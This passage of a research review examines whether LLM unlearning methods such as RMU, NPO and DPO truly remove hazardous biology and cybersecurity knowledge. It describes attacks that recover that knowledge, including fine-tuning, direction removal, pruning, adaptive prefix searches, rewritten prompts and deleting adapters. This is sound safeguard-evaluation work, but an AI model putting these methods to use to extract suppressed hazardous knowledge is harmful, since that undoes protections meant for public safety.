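The DPO results count against the idea that hazardous knowledge is harder to recover from the NPO model only because NPO damaged its general ability, leaving less of everything to recover. The DPO model lost more general knowledge than the NPO model, yet more of its hazardous knowledge could be recovered.

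NPO also seems to have been more selective than DPO. Neither method was meant to suppress answers to WMDP's chemistry questions. The biology version of NPO scored 37.0% on them, while the biology version of DPO scored only 28.6%, not far above guessing. The cybersecurity versions of both scored about 41%.

Still, multiple-choice scores can miss serious damage. The NPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 54.6% on MMLU even though its output was incoherent. If the Zephyr version has the same fault, it is damaged far more than its six-point drop on MMLU suggests, and few developers would want to use it.

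It is also unclear what happened to the half of the accuracy that the NPO model did not regain. Some of the accuracy it did regain may have come from picking the longest option rather than from knowing biology, which makes NPO look more effective. However, fine-tuning on 1,000 samples of harmless biology restored all of the model's accuracy. Unless those samples taught it the missing answers, nearly all of the knowledge was still in the weights.

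A safeguard can still be worth having if it doesn't remove knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since it might be enough to make the knowledge sufficiently hard to reach. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues for removal because a newly discovered jailbreak can extract knowledge that earlier tests failed to reach.

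### Models that never learned the material

Models that really lack the knowledge can help us judge whether harmless samples could have taught the NPO model the answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, after filtering out documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training.

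They measured knowledge on versions of the WMDP questions that are harder to answer using shortcuts. When each answer was scored separately, without showing the model a list of options, accuracy was 36.3% without filtering and 24.4% with it, which is about chance level. On multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, accuracy was 43.0% without filtering and 35.4% with it. The strong filter lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points, and a milder filter avoided almost all of that drop.

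Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens of the biology forget set in 10,000 steps and still found substantial resistance. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also disrupts the activations for harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, even under harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones.

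These results strengthen the first step of the argument, since the tests do not make every model look knowledgeable. They also weaken the case that NPO unlearns deeply. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless text for three passes over at most 1,000 samples of at most 1,024 tokens, or at most about three million tokens in total. The filtered models withstood a hundred times as much. The comparison is loose because the models, training settings and question formats differ. But if NPO had removed half of the knowledge, a full recovery from so little harmless text would be surprising.

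The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Refusal training does act on those tendencies, so in principle a model without hazardous knowledge might still need it.

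Later evidence on the size of the advantage is more mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU with filtering on medical text, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing a filter that had removed individual medical tokens took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing a filter that had dropped whole documents took only 1.5 times as many, although the gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew.

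In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data and interleaved the ordinary training with gradient ascent, the method from which NPO derives, to suppress medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of such text as a model trained with filtering alone.

This result makes relearning speed harder to use as a measure of removal. A filtered model already lacks most of the knowledge, so missing knowledge alone can hardly explain why another model takes 20 times longer to teach. That model must also resist learning, and an unlearning method might produce some of that resistance without removing any knowledge.

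### Unlearning that starts from a trained model

Filtering has to happen before training, while unlearning is meant to repair a model that already exists. Łucki and colleagues limit their conclusion to existing methods and suggest that training that targets only a model's outputs may hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this idea under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

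They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean, but it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

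Two models can therefore behave alike even though only one of them has lost the knowledge. Good outputs were enough to produce a robust model when the weights started from scratch, so robustness seems to depend on whether the old weights remain.

This suggests unlearning a model in the ordinary way and then distilling it, which means training a fresh model to imitate it. Lee and colleagues found that this made three unlearning methods, including RMU, much harder to undo. Because training a fresh model is expensive, they also developed a cheaper version that damages the old weights without discarding them completely:

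$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. When $\alpha$ is 0 the weights don't change, and when $\alpha$ is 1 none of the old weights remain. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. A larger $\alpha$ makes the hidden knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the model takes more computation. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation.

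The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. On WMDP, with a model of about two billion parameters and $\alpha$ at 0.25, the method consistently slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity. It also lowered MMLU performance by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think the main reason is that they could distil on only a tiny amount of text, 0.015% of the original training data. A large developer would not have that constraint, and many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

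## How a claim of unlearning should be tested

A claim that a model has unlearned something is a claim about its weights, but many evaluations check only its answers. Łucki and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators also need to examine the model's internals.

They also call for adaptive tests, designed with knowledge of how a particular safeguard works. Researchers in machine-learning security came to expect such tests after many defences had failed. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting inputs altered to fool a classifier. Łucki's co-author Florian Tramèr later took part in similar work on tools meant to protect photos from facial recognition and artists' work from image generators.

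### How RMU passed its first checks

In one of two checks on their method, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes scored near chance, and the group concluded that the method did more than hide the information superficially.

The second check was a standard automated search for text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Li's group tried it on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, using Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. These details come from a version of the paper that describes the method as CUT, which sets the direction of the disruption differently from RMU.

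Łucki and colleagues call the original checks black-box in their discussion but, correctly, white-box elsewhere in the paper. A probe reads activations, and the search uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each token would affect the result. Li's group had all the access it needed, so the problem was its choice of tests. Even Łucki's own layer reading, another white-box test, recovered almost nothing from RMU.

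*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains why the standard search does badly against RMU. On a hazardous prompt, RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, so that

$$h(x) = c\,\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(x), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{\partial e_i} \approx 0$$

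Here $h(x)$ is the activations for prompt $x$, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(x)$ is the small part that still depends on the prompt, $e_i$ is the numerical form of token $i$, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the loss that the search tries to reduce. Since $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is constant, changing a token affects the loss only through $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. The gradient is then close to zero for every token, so it gives the search almost no information about which tokens to change. This is an approximation, because a small $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ could in principle still change sharply from one token to the next. The gradient would be close to zero whether or not the later layers could still answer the question from clean activations.

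The second reason Łucki's group found is that the RMU model lapsed into nonsense even when they gave it the beginning of a correct answer. The standard search is designed to make a model begin its reply in a particular way, which often works against refusal because the model tends to carry on as it started. The group's adapted search was designed to stop the model from recognising the topic as hazardous, and it restored most of the lost biology accuracy. They warn that noise-based unlearning methods can look misleadingly good when evaluators use the standard search.

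The adapted prefix search can fail too. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that on another RMU model the search barely changed biology accuracy, which went from 28.0% to 27.4%. Direction removal raised the same model's accuracy to 61.2%, and pruning raised it to 53.9%. An evaluator who had tried only the prefix search would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

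### Models behind an interface

After Arditi and Chughtai posted *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* on the forum LessWrong, one of RMU's developers replied that the RMU paper mostly dealt with models offered through an interface, where customers never get the protected weights, so the team had examined only probing and the prompt search. The developer welcomed the wider tests and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. Arditi agreed that the threat model mattered and said the RMU paper had been explicit about it.

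Li and colleagues had also acknowledged that their method doesn't prevent an open model from relearning hazardous information, so its weakness to fine-tuning on the forget set was already known. Łucki's group found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmless samples was enough to recover the information, and that direction removal could recover it without any training.

The developer's reply is a good defence of RMU in the setting it was designed for. A customer who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the protected model, prune it or cancel directions in its activations, so the success of those attacks doesn't show that the service is unsafe. The reply is a much weaker defence of the claim by Li's group that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge. Direction removal refutes that claim for the published RMU model, regardless of who has access to it. Li's group also suggested using unlearning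 to clean models before release, which for an open model would give anyone access to the weights.

Łucki and colleagues accept that RMU assumes black-box access, but argue that powerful open models make white-box robustness increasingly relevant and that white-box tests show whether knowledge is still in the weights. The first reason matters only to developers who release their weights or might lose control of them, while the second applies to anyone who claims that a model no longer has the knowledge.

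Some of the results are also relevant to models that people can use only through an interface. An optimised prefix is ordinary text, although finding one requires access to a model's internals. Text developed on one model can sometimes work on another. For example, the altered questions that Łucki's group wrote using the RMU version of Zephyr also raised the accuracy of the RMU version of Mixtral. Both are open models unlearned with the same method, so this is only weak evidence about a company's private model, but it suggests that keeping the weights secret isn't a complete defence.

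### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a test appears to find knowledge that the model didn't have. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU was published, couldn't have known anything about these people. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on the ones it hadn't seen. An evaluator using those unseen questions to test for hidden knowledge could have mistaken the improvement for recovery.

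The experiment is a good reason to be careful with small gains after fine-tuning on questions. This concern applies less to Łucki's RMU result, which came from fine-tuning on plain text, than to the DPO and NPO results, where some of the recovery could come from getting better at answering test questions.

Feng's group also found that knowledge tends to return after fewer samples when the fine-tuning data has the same format as the unlearning data. Łucki's tests matched the format for all three safeguards, so their figures measure what a well-informed tester can recover. That is reasonable for an adaptive test, but a tester who didn't know the format might need more samples.

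Their argument about prefixes is more surprising. They estimate the information needed to specify the right answers to about 55% of roughly 1,300 questions, and compare it with the amount that a 100-token prefix could hold if each token came from a vocabulary of 32,000:

$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

Although the prefix has just enough room for the answers, the search could not have put them all there, because Łucki's group ran it on only six questions. The correct choices for those six amount to 12 bits, and the search was given no information about the answers to the other questions.

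A prefix could still make a model better at taking tests. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test, then used seven questions to find a prefix for that model. When they put this prefix in front of the questions, the original Llama model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. It seems to me at least as likely that the prefix helped the model guess, or use what it already knew, as that it supplied a list of answers. Any of these effects would inflate the result of a prefix test.

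This matters most for NPO, because test-taking skill alone could explain its score with a prefix. The natural control would be to run the prefix search on a model trained on filtered data, such as O'Brien's, and measure how much its score rises.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. Łucki's tests mostly follow this principle, except for fine-tuning on the forget set. Feng's group writes that the five samples behind RMU's recovery came from the retain set, but Łucki's table lists them as forget-set samples. The mistake matters little, since ten retain-set samples had almost the same effect.

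The second principle, downstream task awareness, is that a test should reflect how people will use the model. Łucki's tests do badly on this because all of their main results depend on the probabilities the model assigns to four answer letters, and few people would ask a model for help that way.

### Correct letters, broken sentences

A model can score much higher when it chooses an answer letter than when it writes the answer. With the adapted prefix, Feng's group measured 53.9% accuracy on the biology questions when they scored letters, but only 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Fine-tuning showed a similar gap, largely restoring accuracy by letter, but the recovery was weaker, especially for NPO, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts.

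Multiple-choice and written tests also gave different results for how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. RMU and NPO both made it slightly harder to get the right letter. For written answers, RMU made success less common on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make it more common than in the original model. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about NPO depending on the format.

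Łucki and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem. They collected 24 prefixes for the RMU model and measured the fluency of the text that followed by how much probability the original Zephyr model assigned to it. With the chat template, text became more fluent as accuracy rose to about 40%, but not reliably beyond that. The prefixes that produced the most fluent text varied widely in accuracy.

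Judging a jailbreak by whether the model sounds cooperative is unreliable. For this reason, Łucki and colleagues criticize evaluations that search replies for keywords or ask another model to grade them. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, because a model may select the right option without being able to explain it, as often happened in *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*.

RMU's behaviour in ordinary conversation suggests a reason. When asked how to protect against bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon produced disconnected phrases. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the model's own words on a sensitive topic add more noise. A prefix might suppress the noise long enough for the model to choose a multiple-choice answer, but the noise might return once the model starts explaining.

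To estimate how much an attacker would benefit, an evaluator would need to read the model's written answers as well as score its multiple-choice ones. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and limiting how much information a test may add.

### What prompts alone can find

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, without looking inside the models. They translated questions, rewrote them as poems, replaced technical terms and preceded them with worked examples from unrelated subjects. Accuracy increased by as much as 1,750%.

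That figure describes a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions, which is still below chance. Doshi and Cooper Stickland counted a refusal or a meaningless reply as wrong, and they had selected models that scored under 20%, so much of the improvement may have come from getting the models to name an option at all. On the WMDP biology questions, the best prompt raised the score of Zephyr's RMU version from 14.6% to 29.3%, only a little above chance.

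They then took the same model, the published RMU model that Łucki's group also used, and fine-tuned it on general web text. Its accuracy rose to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% for the original Zephyr. Anyone who had relied on the rewritten questions would have thought the model knew almost nothing about the subject.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried similar prompts on eight unlearning methods across three model families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference. One method, ELM, failed badly. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the questions raised its biology accuracy to 57.3%. The text contained no answers, so the result is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, and the test required no access to the weights.

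The prompts had no comparable effect on the other methods. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust and suggest that it removes the targeted knowledge, partly because their probes also found nothing. But direction removal and fine-tuning show that the RMU version of Zephyr still has that knowledge. Four of the other methods that resisted the prompts had also reduced the model's general ability, so their low scores may partly reflect damage to the model.

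Jang and colleagues argue that answer formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single letter from A to D, but about 40% of those were correct, compared with about 30% overall. This explanation fits many of Doshi and Cooper Stickland's gains but not Łucki's, because Łucki's group always took the most probable letter, before and after each test. Jang and colleagues also recommend more white-box testing.

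Black-box tests can also show whether a model's responses reveal what its developer tried to remove, which WMDP accuracy doesn't measure. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied methods including NPO and DPO. Using only the retained data and the model's outputs, they identified the forgotten people or things every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. This doesn't recover the answers, but a developer who wanted to keep the topic itself private would have failed.

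### Testing practice in 2026

Some researchers now report how well unlearning survives an attempt to reverse it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) measured this by retraining models on one part of the WMDP questions and testing them on another. When the questions were split into two parts, its layered version of RMU scored 30–41% on the first part after retraining on the second, compared with 45–51% for ordinary RMU. The advantage disappeared when the models were retrained on the first part and tested on the second (43–53% for the layered version and 45–48% for ordinary RMU), and low accuracy before retraining would not have shown either result.

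In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* adopted Deeb and Roger's retraining test. It reports accuracy before and after retraining, and two measures of general ability. Retraining raised accuracy on cybersecurity from 28.7% to 54.6% for ordinary RMU, and from 28.8% to 53.9% for a version modified for robustness. The modification barely helped in this case, though the two methods would have looked equally successful if judged only by their WMDP scores before retraining.

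These papers are about robustness, so naturally they test for it, but papers about the balance between forgetting and general ability don't always. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that changes activations for unwanted material while leaving those for other material almost unchanged. It reports accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, several measures on TOFU, and a test of whether the model still treats TOFU's forgotten examples as familiar. It includes no fine-tuning test, no attempt to reverse the change in activations and no adaptive prompts.

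On Zephyr, the method lowered biology accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% and MMLU from 60.8% to 48.7%. Wang and colleagues say that a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting, because a method may simply ruin the model, as gradient ascent did when it brought both scores down to about 24%. They also criticise training on refusals because it may suppress knowledge only on the surface, but they don't test whether their own method goes deeper.

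An adaptive test would be very easy here. The method adds small modules, called adapters, to the model and leaves all the original weights unchanged. Removing an adapter restores the original computation, as Wang and colleagues note, so anyone who has the weights can undo the unlearning by deleting the adapters. They present this design as an advantage, and it might be one for a company that keeps its model behind an interface.
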